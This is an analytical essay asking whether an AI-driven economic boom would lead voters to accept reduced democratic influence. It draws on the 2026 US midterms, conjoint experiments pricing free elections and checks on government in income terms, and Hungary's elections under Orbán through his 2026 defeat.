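The Republicans would very likely have lost seats in any case. The president's party lost House seats in 20 of the 22 midterms from 1938 to 2022, according to Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* (2025). The average loss from 1946 to 2022 was about 25 seats, calculated from the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan's figures for each election. A Democratic gain of 46 is nearly twice that, even though fewer districts are now competitive.

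Some equations try to predict the size of the loss. smotus fitted one to midterms since 1950:

seats gained = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × seats held

Income growth is the percentage increase in real disposable income per head between the spring of the year before the election and the first quarter of election year. Approval is the percentage of Americans who approve of the president, and seats held is the number that the president's party has to defend. In the spring of 2026 Trump's approval stood at 39%, and the Republicans held 218 seats. With no income growth at all, the equation gives

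−49.9 + 0 + 46.8 − 43.6 = −46.7

or a loss of about 47 seats. Each point of income growth would have saved about five. Income growth had been weak for several quarters, so a forecast of 41 to 47 seats lost would have been reasonable, and it would have been close to the result.

The match is partly luck, because the published coefficients are rounded. With 218 seats to defend, rounding the last coefficient alone could change the prediction by about eleven seats. But a second model, by Michael Lewis-Beck and Charles Tien, also predicts a loss, based on presidential approval and the recent change in disposable income. In October 2025 it predicted a loss of 28 seats, and by February 2026, after Trump's approval had fallen, it predicted a loss of 49.

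These equations don't isolate the economy, because approval reflects everything people like or dislike about a president, including prices, the war and corruption. Trump's approval was 38% in the early exit polls. The equations do allow a rough estimate of how much a better economy would have helped the Republicans. If real income had grown by 4%, about as fast as output did in the third quarter, and approval had stayed at 39%, the first equation would give a loss of 25 seats, the average for a midterm. The Republicans would still have lost the House. To avoid losing any seats, they would have needed income growth of nearly 9%. Fast-rising incomes would presumably have improved Trump's approval too, so this understates the benefit by an unknown amount.

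Concern about democracy also hurt the Republicans. About three in ten voters in the AP poll named the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about eight in ten of those voted for a Democrat. They therefore supplied roughly 24 points of the Democrats' 56% (0.3 × 0.8), and the Democrats won only about 46% of all other voters. Most of the voters who named democracy would probably have voted Democratic anyway. Such voters were more common among the well-off, who were happier with the economy than others were. In households with incomes above $200,000, about as many people named democracy as named the economy.

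### Growth that did not reach pay

About six in ten voters with incomes below $50,000 said that they were worse off than two years earlier. Pocketbook voters would say this when output rises by 3% or 4% and real wages by less than 1%. The response also runs against Bartels's finding that poorer Americans become more supportive of the president's party when incomes near the top grow. In 2026 the gains from rising share prices went mostly to people who owned a lot of shares, and poorer voters showed no sign of rewarding the president's party for those gains.

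A few explanations could reconcile the two. Bartels studied presidential elections, and the top earners in his figures lived mainly on their salaries. Perhaps voters tolerate large gains at the top as long as their own pay is rising or prices are stable. The wealth may also have become more conspicuous. The heads of technology companies had attended state dinners and travelled abroad with Trump, and most voters said he did not fight for people like them.

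Seventeen months before the vote, Morris (2025) argued in *The economic vibes are very bad for Republicans* that Americans had been pessimistic about the economy since about 2008 and felt that the system was rigged against them, so that holding office had become a disadvantage. The 2026 result fits this well, as does the recent history of the House, which will have changed hands five times in 20 years. If Morris is right, a government that presided over an AI boom would start at a disadvantage that moderate prosperity wouldn't be enough to overcome.

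### The kinds of economic voting that fit

The midterms count against the idea that voters reward output, share prices or low unemployment in themselves, since all three looked good for the government. Growth may have saved the Republicans from a worse result, but an equation that uses only income, approval and seats held predicts about the loss they suffered, which leaves little for growth to explain.

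Voting on real income or on inflation fits the result much better. The result doesn't show which of the two matters more, since higher prices were the main reason real income had stalled. It also doesn't distinguish pocketbook from sociotropic voting, because most voters had a poor opinion of both the national economy and their own finances, and both judgements were associated with voting Democratic. The result is consistent with sociotropic voting if voters judge the national economy by how it seems to them and pay little attention to GDP.

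But voters in the midterms were mostly punishing the government for an economy they thought was doing badly. The results therefore can't show whether voters would reward a government if they thought the economy was doing well, which is what premise 2 is about. They show only that strong growth and a rising stock market weren't enough to make people feel prosperous in 2026.

The election was also an imperfect test of economic voting. Trump was not on any ballot, as he pointed out afterwards, and researchers disagree about how much the economy affects votes for Congress. One election is also too little evidence to separate the effects of an unpopular war, new tariffs and a president whom six in ten voters disapproved of.

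A later AI boom could differ in almost every respect that mattered in 2026. Growth of 4% is high for the United States but not extraordinary, since the economy had also grown at a 4% rate in the second quarter of 2025, as a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows. Voters would probably notice growth of 8% or 10%. If AI then made goods cheaper, falling prices would help the government, whereas rising prices hurt Trump. If AI raised wages for some years, as it does in the middle stage of Korinek and Suh's model, the income equations would predict large gains for the government. If it took people's jobs instead, the governing party might lose much more than the Republicans did in 2026.

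The midterms are more informative about the early part of a boom, when companies are building data centres and AI has not yet made much else cheaper. AI companies then compete with households for electricity, builders and credit. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point in the year before the vote, and many analysts blame AI companies' borrowing for much of the rise in long-term interest rates, though The National Memo doubts this. A government could lose an election or two at this stage, and any electoral reward would go to its successor.

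Only a quarter of voters called AI crucial, and the parties were level on who would handle it better, so few people can have voted mainly for or against AI. This could change if one party promised to slow AI down and the other to speed it up. The six in ten who expect AI to do more harm than good could then vote on that concern, and would have to weigh it directly against prosperity.

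## What people would give up for higher income

Premise 3 is that a government gains more votes from prosperity than it loses from reduced human influence. The 2026 midterms couldn't serve as a test of this, because few people voted mainly on AI and many didn't feel prosperous. Researchers have tested a similar tradeoff in surveys by offering people imaginary countries where they would earn more, but where there are no free elections or the government ignores the courts.

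### The price of free elections

Most of these surveys use a conjoint experiment. Respondents see two countries described by the same short list of features, with the details set at random by a computer, and choose the one they would rather live in. One country might have free elections and give the respondent an income 10% below average, while the other has no free elections and an income 25% above average. Researchers can learn little from a single choice, since the respondent may have based it on another feature, such as the health system. But over thousands of choices the other features balance out, and researchers can see how much more often people choose a country because it has free elections.

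*Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of countries, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The countries differed in elections, the respondent's own income, average income, income inequality, the health system, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

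Because income is one of the features, researchers can express the others in terms of income. Willingness to pay is the rise in income at which the average respondent would accept losing a feature:

willingness to pay = (effect of the feature ÷ effect of a 100% rise in income) × 100%

In Brazil, free elections affected a country's rating 1.68 times as much as a 100% rise in income did, so willingness to pay was 168% of the average income. A Brazilian on the average income would have needed 2.68 times that income to accept a country without free elections. The table gives the results for all three countries as percentages of the national average income.

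| What the respondent would lose | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health system | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| More equal incomes | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% of national income | 5% | −2% | 1% |

These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for elections in France, for example, runs from about 126% to 347%. But even the low end is more than a government could offer voters in one term. In the United States, the average respondent would have wanted about $13,000 more a month.

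Respondents cared a good deal about their own income but hardly at all about national income (last row), which had a statistically significant effect only in Brazil. If most of the gains from an AI boom went to AI companies and their shareholders, they would do very little to make everyone else accept reduced human influence. This is compatible with the evidence for sociotropic voting. Voters may use the national economy to judge a government's competence or predict their own pay, but respondents in the experiment already knew what they would earn.

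An average can be high even if most people would accept much less, so Adserà and colleagues also estimated each person's preferences separately. When two countries differed only in whether they had free elections, about three-quarters of respondents preferred the country with free elections. For a majority to prefer the country without them, everyone's income would have had to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France and 500% in the United States.

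Adserà and colleagues conclude that the public is a strong barrier against the loss of democracy. They also doubt the common account in which elected leaders remove checks on government one at a time while keeping their voters' support. But the only democratic institution their experiment varied was free elections, so it can't show how much extra income people would want in return for a weaker parliament or court.

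### The price of a single check

A later experiment measured how much income people would give up for individual checks on government. In the summer of 2024, nearly 13,000 people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden chose between imaginary countries that differed in the respondent's income, whether elections were free, and five checks on government. The government might censor critical media, restrict opposition protests, ignore court rulings, escape parliamentary oversight or bend the law when it faced a pressing problem.

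Respondents again valued free elections most. The average respondent would have given them up for an income rise of 197% in Sweden, 101% in Spain, 90% in Israel, 72% in Hungary, 71% in Britain and 60% in Portugal. Individual checks on government were worth much less. In Israel, Hungary, Britain and Spain, respondents valued parliamentary oversight least, and would have given it up for a rise of between 13% (Israel) and 43% (Spain). Poles and Portuguese put the lowest value on the opposition's freedom to protest, and Swedes on a government that doesn't bend the law, at between 17% and 29%.

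In every country, it would have taken a larger rise in income for a majority to accept losing all five checks at once than to accept losing free elections. In Sweden, it would have taken a rise of about 500% for a majority to accept losing all five.

The researchers conclude that a leader who wants to escape the checks on government will do better to remove them gradually, because voters decide one election at a time and a government only needs enough growth to cover the latest loss. The total loss is the same at either speed. If five checks are worth 30% of income each, they are worth 150% together, whether they are removed in one year or over twenty.

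Suppose AI raises growth to 6% a year and all of it reaches households. After a four-year term, people are 26% richer, or about 17% richer than they would have been with ordinary growth of 2%. A 17% gain is enough to compensate Israelis for losing parliamentary oversight, but not Spaniards, and it is far less than people in any country would require to give up free elections. Growth in the next term could offset another loss, but only if voters get used to each loss and stop holding it against the government. People seem to get used to higher incomes within a few years, but that doesn't show they would get used to a censored press as quickly.

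The seven-country prices for elections are mostly lower than those of Adserà and colleagues, probably as much because the lists of features differed as because the countries did. In the earlier experiment, the absence of free elections was the only thing respondents knew about political freedom, so they may have imagined censorship and secret police as well. In the later experiment, respondents also knew whether the press was free and whether the government obeyed the courts. The researchers warn that a different list would have produced different prices. They are more confident in the ranking, in which elections come first in every country.

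### Prosperity, personal wealth and safety

The ranking also holds outside Europe. Between December 2022 and May 2023, more than 35,000 people in 32 countries, half of them under authoritarian governments, chose between imaginary countries in a similar experiment. Free and fair elections made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose a country, and economic prosperity instead of hardship made them 15 points more likely. Free speech had a slightly smaller effect than prosperity. Limits on the leader's power had a much smaller effect, and respondents didn't consider them very important to democracy.

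Prosperity outweighed free speech or limits on the leader alone, and nearly outweighed elections, but it did not outweigh any two of the three together. The researchers see this as good news for governments that hold elections and deliver growth but escape most other limits on their power. The result doesn't show how much extra income would make up for each loss, because the lists gave no income figures. The researchers also recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which attracted too many educated respondents in some countries.

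National prosperity had a large effect in the 32-country experiment, while national income had almost none in the experiment by Adserà and colleagues. The likely reason is that respondents in the 32 countries were not told their own income and assumed they would share in the hardship of a poor country. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) included both the country's wealth and the respondent's own. People were keener to avoid being poor themselves than to avoid living in a poor country.

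Chu and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people each in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Respondents were 14 to 21 percentage points less likely to choose a country with unfair elections, a military coup, a hereditary ruler or a small unelected elite than one with free and fair elections. Severe repression of free expression and protest lowered the likelihood by 12 points, and a leader who could almost always bypass parliament and the courts lowered it by 7. Respondents were 12 points more likely to choose a country where they would be wealthy instead of poor, so personal wealth mattered about as much as civil liberties and more than institutional checks.

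But respondents were choosing whether to be "wealthier than most" or "poorer than most" in their country, and a boom can't make everyone wealthier than most. If part of the appeal was being richer than other people, an AI boom that raised all incomes equally would increase acceptance by less than the 12 points.

People might give up more for safety than for income. Chu and colleagues' respondents generally preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them, but they wouldn't give up free elections for wealth. Crime had no significant effect in the 32-country experiment, perhaps because the wording presented it as a general social problem rather than a danger to the respondent. If Chu and colleagues are right, people might accept losing influence more readily in return for the fall in crime that Kulveit and colleagues expect from a state run with AI than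 in return for higher incomes. But there is less danger to remove in countries that are already fairly safe.

### Whether hardship or comfort lowers the price

People who are struggling might give up political influence for a smaller gain in income than people who are comfortable. Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, tested this on 623 Americans in August 2024, using imaginary countries that varied in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. In some countries everyone's basic needs were met, in others people like the respondent were wealthy, and in others they were poor.

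Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that support for democratic principles weakens under economic hardship. Northwestern University's *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans’ commitment to democratic ideals*, which summarises the research, adds that disadvantaged respondents became more tolerant of biased media and unequal treatment by the law. Part of the pattern arises simply because people are less likely to choose any country in which they would be poor, including one with fair courts. To show that poverty made them care less about fair courts, a study has to show that it narrowed the gap between how often they chose countries with fair courts and countries with unfair ones. Mortenson and Nisbet found that the effect of each democratic feature varied with economic conditions, but they say they can't establish statistically which of the two influences the other.

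The 32-country experiment counts against their conclusion. People who found it hard to live on their income gave the economy no higher priority relative to democracy than comfortable people did, and they responded a little less to everything on the list. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because respondents in one were given a description of hardship, while those in the other reported whether they were experiencing it.

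If hardship does make people value democratic principles less, an AI boom that made everyone comfortable would make them value those principles more, and they would want more income in exchange for their influence as the boom went on. The midterms fit this idea to some extent, since well-off voters were more likely to name democracy as the top issue. However, prosperity made up for unfair courts among Mortenson and Nisbet's respondents, who chose a country with such courts more than half the time when everyone's needs there were met.

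Adserà and colleagues provide better evidence that people with higher incomes want more money to give up free elections. Americans, who were much richer than Brazilians, wanted about six times as much, although the two sums were fairly similar as percentages of average income. Richer people within each country also wanted more than poorer ones. If this also holds over time, a boom that doubled incomes would roughly double the sum people wanted, so a government couldn't rely on growth to make the same payment more tempting.

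### Voters who choose between candidates

In real elections, voters choose between candidates, not countries, and the candidate who would weaken the courts may be the only one who shares their views on tax. Graham and Svolik (2020) studied this conflict in *Democracy in America?* by asking Americans to choose between imaginary candidates for a state legislature who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates had also endorsed an undemocratic measure, such as one targeting the free press or opposition voters.

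In a 2019 draft of the article, Graham and Svolik estimated that a candidate who endorsed such a measure lost about 11% of the vote. With the combinations of party and policy usual in real elections, the loss fell to 5.5%, a figure the published version lowers to 3.5%. According to the draft, fewer than 15% of respondents would vote against their own party's candidate to punish an undemocratic position. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely.

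Graham and Svolik explain this with a simple model. Imagine voters spread along a line according to their views on policy, with one candidate towards each end. Each voter prefers the closer candidate but dislikes undemocratic behaviour. Voters near the middle will choose whichever candidate is more democratic, and the part of the line they occupy has the length

δ / (α × d)

where δ is how much voters care about democracy, α is how much they care about policy, and d is the distance between the candidates. If the candidates move twice as far apart, half as many voters put democracy first, even though nobody cares about it any less. Voters who could easily have switched between two moderate candidates now have too much to lose.

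AI policy could increase that distance. If one party promised rapid AI growth and the other promised to stop it, people who wanted the growth would have a strong reason to keep supporting the first party even if it undermined the courts. Opponents of AI would likewise have a strong reason to overlook undemocratic behavior by the second party.

A real election gave a similar result. The day before a 2017 special election for a US House seat in Montana, one candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day. Only moderate supporters of the candidate's party seem to have changed their vote because of the attack, and he won.

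Experimental work by Frederiksen from 2022, which Mortenson and Nisbet cite, suggests that voters in countries with more democratic experience may be less likely to punish an incumbent who behaves undemocratically. Yet in the 32-country experiment, people in the oldest democracies (Australia, Britain and the United States) valued democratic features more than people elsewhere did. Both could be true if people in old democracies trust their institutions to survive a bad government. That trust would make them slow to react to a gradual loss of influence.

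Adserà and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their own. Candidates in such experiments usually do something small or ambiguous, so it makes sense that people tolerate that but refuse a country without free elections, which has lost the central part of democracy.

The candidate studies also allow a rough comparison with economic voting. By Fair's estimates, an AI boom that raised growth by four points would add about 2.8 points to the government's vote. The penalty for one undemocratic position is similar, at 3.5% to 5.5%. Premise 3 could therefore fail even if only a few voters cared enough about checks on government to switch, because the electoral reward for growth is also modest. The comparison is weak because the candidate studies use hypothetical state legislators while Fair's estimates concern actual presidents, but both effects are measured in votes, unlike the willingness-to-pay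 figures.

### How far to trust the prices

The highest prices fall outside the range of incomes that respondents saw. In the experiment by Adserà and colleagues, the respondent's income was 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.25 times the national average, which for an American meant between $4,800 and $7,500 a month. The figure of 219% assumes that a tripling of income would have the same effect per percentage point as these smaller differences.

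The seven-country experiment took its income figures from Adserà and colleagues, so it has the same weakness, but the weakness affects some of its prices more than others. Two countries in a pair could differ by at most 45% of the average income (1.25 − 0.8). The prices for parliamentary oversight are all below that, so respondents did face choices in which the extra income was about what the oversight was worth to them. The prices for free elections are all above it, so no pair offered that much extra income.

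Adserà and colleagues tested for one departure from a straight line, in which people mind losing income more than they enjoy gaining it, and found no sign of it. Over larger amounts the line probably bends, because an extra $1,000 means less to someone already rich. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling is worth the same. The table shows how this assumption would change the prices if the measured effect of income holds at the average income.

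| Loss | Price on a straight line | Price with a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary oversight, Israel | 13% | 14% |
| Parliamentary oversight, Spain | 43% | 54% |
| Free elections, Portugal | 60% | 82% |
| Free elections, Brazil | 168% | about 440% |
| Free elections, United States | 219% | about 800% |

The income gain people would require to give up a single check hardly changes, while the gain they would require to give up elections becomes so large that no plausible boom could produce it within a few terms. This strengthens the case that losses would come gradually.

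There is also a reason to think the prices are too high. Respondents can easily overlook a 10% difference in income when they also read that a country has no free elections. If they ignored small differences that would matter to them in real life, the experiments underestimate the effect of income. Because the price is calculated by dividing by that effect, it would then be too high. Someone who chooses the democratic country in a survey might think longer about an actual offer of 25% more pay.

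The rise in income that people value as much as free elections also depends on whether it is calculated from their ratings of countries or their choices between them. The published figures use the ratings. In France, free elections raised the chance that people chose a country by about 40 percentage points and a 100% rise in income raised it by about 10, so the choices imply a figure of roughly 400%, compared with 236% from the ratings. In Sweden, both effects were about 50 points, so the choices imply 100%, about half the figure from the ratings.

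The figures for majorities are even less certain, because they require estimating each person's preferences from only 10 or 14 ratings. According to the estimates of Adserà and colleagues, about 40% of French respondents would dislike living in a richer country even if they became richer themselves. A few may really feel that way, but random error seems a better explanation for most of these results.

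Adserà and colleagues told respondents to assume that prices were the same in every country. Their results therefore apply to people who earn more, but not directly to people whose money goes further because AI has made some goods cheaper. Since people tend to notice price rises more than cuts, they might give up less for cheaper goods than for an equivalent pay rise.

### A loss that voters only partly see

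In all these experiments, participants saw the loss listed openly. A government that weakens a court would be unlikely to present it that way. It might call the change a reform, and most people would never have a case before that court. Elections held while checks on government were weakening are a better test of how voters respond when the loss is not spelled out.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose a check on government is worth 40% of income to a voter who understands what losing it would mean, and she notices only part of the loss. The gain in income needed to offset it is then

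gain needed = 40% × share of the loss she sees

| Share of the loss she sees | Gain that offsets it |
|---|---|
| All of it | 40% |
| Half | 20% |
| A quarter | 10% |
| A tenth | 4% |

If she sees a quarter of the loss, she would accept it for a 10% rise in income. The four-year AI boom in the earlier example made people 17% richer than ordinary growth would have, which is more than enough. If a survey described the whole loss, she would turn down a 17% rise, and researchers would conclude that her influence was safe.

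However, the voter may also give the government credit for only part of the gain. If she thinks half of it came from the AI companies, the 17% counts as 8.5%, just short of the 10% needed. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether voters overlook more of the loss than of the government's part in the growth. The studies of oil and commodity booms suggest that voters often give governments too much credit for growth, which would help the government here.

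Abolishing elections is hard to hide, so this kind of discount would mostly apply to the other checks. But elections can continue while becoming less fair. Research reviewed by the 32-country team found that people are only moderately good at judging whether an election was fair, and that their answers depend partly on whether their own side won. If Americans noticed only a quarter of a loss of fairness, and valued fair elections as highly as Adserà and colleagues found, the extra income they would need in exchange would fall from 219% to about 55%.

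### Influence that the experiments leave out

These lists mostly leave out the influence people could lose to AI. If the seven-country experiment included a country in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, its description would list free elections, an uncensored press, a government that obeys the courts, and an income for the respondent of twice the average. Nearly everyone would choose that country. The description would not show that the state no longer needed its citizens' taxes, that employers no longer needed their work, or that ministers relied on AI systems to tell them what the law was.

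A researcher could add such features. A list might state that companies and the government "can run without most people's work", and respondents would weigh that against income. Their answers are hard to predict. If people overlook the influence they have because their work is needed, as Kulveit and colleagues suspect, they might give up little income to keep it. But they might object strongly once someone pointed out the loss. In 2026, six in ten American voters expected AI to do more harm than good, which suggests that they could be willing to give up more income to avoid losing influence to machines than to avoid losing the same influence to a parliament or a president.

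Experience could also change how much extra income people would want in return for giving up influence. Someone who had lost a job to AI would understand what it meant for an employer not to need her, whereas a survey respondent has to imagine it. But someone without work who lived comfortably on payments from AI profits might find that she missed neither the job nor the bargaining power that came with it.

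The experiments also guarantee the higher income, so a respondent who chooses the country without free elections has no reason to ask who could take it away later. In an AI boom, people who had lost their influence would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI to keep their income. A one-in-three chance of later losing all income would, on average, cancel out a 50% rise (⅔ × 1.5 = 1). Someone who took that risk into account would want far more income than any of these experiments suggest, and would have good reason to refuse any amount if the loss could never be reversed.

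## Elections held while checks on government weakened

In Hungary, pay rose quickly for years while the government weakened the courts, parliament and the press. Voters re-elected it three times before removing it in April 2026. Elections in Hungary, Turkey and Poland test premise 3.

### Pay, prices and votes in Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, which let it rewrite the constitution without other parties' help. It cut the powers of the Constitutional Court, put loyalists in charge of supervisory bodies and redrew the constituencies, while friendly businessmen bought much of the press.

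The V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index uses experts' ratings to score countries from 0 to 1 on how free their elections are and how well courts, parliament and civil liberties restrain the government. *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026) reports that Hungary's score fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. Hungary's democracy score on the polling website PolitPro fell from 69 out of 100 in 2010 to 37 in 2020 and 33 in 2025, which suggests that most of the decline came before the 2022 election.

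The table compares votes with the changes in take-home pay after inflation and in consumer prices over the four calendar years before each April election. The changes come from the annual figures of KSH, Hungary's statistical office.

| Election | Real pay over four years | Prices over four years | Governing party's vote | Change in its vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −3% | +24% | Socialists, 19.3% | −23.9 |
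| 2014 | +4% | +17% | Fidesz, 44.9% | −7.9 |
| 2018 | +28% | +3% | Fidesz, 49.3% | +4.4 |
| 2022 | +28% | +15% | Fidesz, 54.1% | +4.9 |
| 2026 | +14% | +46% | Fidesz, 38.6% | −15.5 |

Votes in Hungary closely followed pay up to 2022. The Socialists' vote collapsed after a term in which pay fell. Fidesz lost votes after a term in which pay barely rose, and gained votes after each of the two terms in which pay rose by 28%. That is slightly more than the 26% rise that four years of 6% growth would bring in the earlier example of an AI boom. Pay rose by about 63% over those two terms together, close to the 72% that Hungarians in the seven-country experiment wanted in return for giving up free elections.

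Orbán's government can't take credit for all of this. European Union (EU) funds paid for much of Hungary's public investment, and wages also rose fast in neighbouring countries. But voters often reward governments for windfalls, and Hungarian voters seem to have done so while the courts and the press lost their independence.

Fidesz still won comfortably in 2014, which wages don't explain. One likely reason is that in 2013 the government ordered energy companies to cut household gas and electricity prices and to print the saving on every bill in orange, the party's colour. An AI company that made something cheaper would have no reason to credit the government on its bills.

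### The defeat of April 2026

Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 53.2% of the party-list vote to Fidesz's 38.6%, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). It took 141 of the 199 seats on a record turnout of 79.6%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

A prediction based on recent income growth would have been badly wrong about this election. In March 2026, the month before the vote, average take-home pay was 9.3% higher than a year earlier after inflation, and prices had risen by only 1.8%, according to KSH's *Average gross earnings at HUF 779,800* (2026). Median take-home pay had risen by 13.2% before inflation, so the gains weren't confined to high earners. The government had raised tax allowances for families and exempted many mothers from income tax, and in January it paid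 soldiers and police a bonus worth six months' salary. It had paid similar bonuses and tax refunds before the 2022 election, which it won.

Many people nevertheless blame the economy for the defeat. In its report on the election, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, writes that the system depended on showing that most people supported it, and that the economic crisis of recent years wore that majority down. *Fünf Gründe, warum Orbán in Ungarn abgewählt wurde*, in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, similarly argues that Hungarians overlooked corruption as long as they felt that life was getting better for ordinary people.

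The explanation holds if people were reacting to prices. Real pay fell only in 2023, by about 3%, and had more than recovered a year later, but prices had risen by 46% in four years and stayed high. If Hungarians think about inflation as Stantcheva's American respondents do, the government got little credit for the pay rises that came with it. Voters may also punish losses more than they reward gains, so the fall in 2023 could have counted for more than the recovery. Living standards also depend on more than pay. The economy had stagnated, and many people thought hospitals and other public services were getting worse.

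### The reasons voters gave

In January 2026 the polling firm Medián (2026) asked 1,000 Hungarians to explain their choice of party in their own words, and corruption came up more often than prices. Among Tisza's voters, 32% wanted a change of government, another 32% hoped for change in general, 13% wanted an end to corruption and 6% wanted to change the whole system. No other reason exceeded 5%. Fidesz's voters most often said the government had proved itself. Economic reasons were among their next most common, and many felt they had never lived so well.

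In the last days of the campaign, the research firm 21 Kutatóközpont asked people why they wanted a new government (444, *21 Kutatóközpont*, 2026). The most common answer was corruption and the network of power around Fidesz, followed by general dissatisfaction with the government and the state of the country. Many had watched public services decline while people close to the government became conspicuously rich. In the same survey, Fidesz's ratings on the economy and security were somewhat better than its overall support, so some people who thought it managed the economy well apparently voted against it anyway.

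In a Medián survey after the election, 49% of respondents blamed corruption for Fidesz's defeat and 19% blamed falling living standards, according to Daily News Hungary. This is weaker evidence, because respondents were asked why Fidesz had lost and could answer from what they had seen in the news. Memories of the vote had also shifted by then. Telex's *66-25* (2026) reported that 59% of respondents in a Medián poll from the week after the vote remembered voting for Tisza, a larger share than actually did.

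Corruption was not new in 2026. Kurier cites *Financial Times* figures showing that 13 businessmen received 14% of the money from public contracts under Orbán, compared with 1% before 2010. Social Europe points out that economic stagnation and poor public services weren't new either, and hadn't prevented Fidesz from winning in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Voters may have become less willing to tolerate corruption once prices rose, as premise 3 suggests. But there was also a scandal in February 2024, when Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man who had helped cover up child abuse. She resigned, and Magyar became famous by breaking with the government.

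Hardly any of Tisza's voters gave the independence of the courts or the freedom of the press as their main reason for supporting it. They were angry that politicians' friends were getting rich, which weaker courts and a compliant press had made much easier. So the election shows that voters will punish a government for some of the results of weakening checks on its power, but not that they will punish the weakening itself.

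### An experiment before the 2022 election

In *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?* (2023), Natasha Wunsch and Theresa Gessler tested whether Hungarians would accept weaker courts in exchange for other things they wanted. Between late December 2021 and mid-January 2022, 1,829 people chose between imaginary political leaders, shown in ten pairs. The leaders differed in what they thought of judges, how they would help the economy recover, how far they would protect traditional culture and what they saw as the main purpose of democratic government. Wunsch and Gessler left out party names because respondents who see one may ignore everything else.

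Respondents were 25 percentage points less likely to choose leaders who wanted to remove judges for obstructing the government than leaders who supported independent courts. They slightly preferred leaders who would protect Hungarian traditions. It made no significant difference overall whether a leader offered direct payments, public investment or less bureaucracy, and none of these offers reduced the penalty for wanting to remove judges.

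Wunsch and Gessler expected different groups of Orbán's supporters to overlook the same behaviour for different reasons, and they found some signs of this. Poorer respondents were about six points more attracted to direct payments than richer ones, and punished leaders who would remove judges about three points less. Religious respondents cared more about traditional culture and rewarded support for independent courts slightly less.

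These differences show that groups want different things, but not that the payments made anyone more willing to accept the removal of judges. Someone can like direct payments and also be fairly indifferent to judges. To show that people traded one for the other, the experiment would have to show that poorer people minded the removal of judges less when the same leader also offered them money.

Three months later, 54% of voters chose Fidesz. Wunsch and Gessler note that Orbán, unlike the leaders in their experiment, had never campaigned on dismantling democratic safeguards, and that he justified his reforms by pointing to similar arrangements in other countries. Party loyalty also affected how people saw the issue. Fidesz supporters rated the removal of judges about a point higher on a seven-point scale than supporters of left-wing parties did.

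### Media, electoral rules and the opposition

Electoral rules, as well as the economy, could have kept Fidesz in office. Civita (2026), a Norwegian think tank, points out that Orbán changed the electoral system to benefit his party and kept his large majority in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In 2014 the party's vote share fell by almost eight points, but it still won two-thirds of the seats. The rules can explain only how votes became seats, not why Fidesz's vote share rose in each of the next two elections. In 2026 they helped Tisza, because they favour whichever party comes first, as Gizińska (2026) notes in *Elections in Hungary*.

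The government's control of the media could have influenced how people voted. By 2026 it controlled more than 80% of the media, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026). Social Europe describes how the government had blamed the country's problems on Brussels, migrants, the financier George Soros and Ukraine's president. Many voters probably believed this, and the government would presumably have won a smaller share of the vote in 2018 and 2022 with a free press. But it still controlled most of the media when it lost. Changes to the courts may be easier to hide from voters than changes in prices.

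A divided opposition helped Fidesz in 2014 and 2018, because a candidate could win a constituency without a majority. In 2022, the main opposition parties united behind a single candidate for prime minister, Péter Márki-Zay, but still lost by nearly 20 points. Magyar seems to have offered voters more than a united opposition. By June 2025, 53% of voters considered him fit to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, according to Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute.

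Most Fidesz voters stayed loyal even in 2026. In Medián's surveys shortly before the election, the party had lost a quarter of its 2022 voters, but only about an eighth of them had gone to Tisza. Magyar's majority came mainly from people who hadn't voted in 2022 and from people who had supported the united opposition, nearly nine-tenths of whom backed him.

Some of this loyalty depended on Fidesz being in power. Its support in Medián's polls fell from 30% of adults before the election to 21% a week after it and 16% by November, according to Teraz.sk's *Tiszu by volilo 55 percent voličov, Orbánov Fidesz iba 16 percent* (2026). Part of the fall happened because people like to side with a winner. But Fidesz had been strongest among people with only a primary education, and Review of Democracy's *The Dependence Paradox* (2026) links this to their dependence, drawing on a visit to a village where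 most people expected Fidesz to win. In many Hungarian villages the mayor decides who gets a public works job, so voting for the opposition could seem risky.

The electoral rules and the media changed little between 2022 and 2026, so they can't explain why Fidesz won one election and lost the next. Prices, the scandals and the challenger all changed, and a single election can't show how much each mattered.

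### Turkey

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) came to power in 2002, after a financial crisis. Turkey's economy grew by about 7% a year over the next five years, and the party's share of the vote rose from 34% in 2002 to 47% in 2007 and 50% in 2011. But the AKP did most to weaken checks on government later, especially after a failed military coup in 2016, when it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and jailed many journalists. Voters who rewarded the early growth made the party strong enough to weaken those checks later, when growth was less impressive, but they weren't accepting weaker checks in return for growth.

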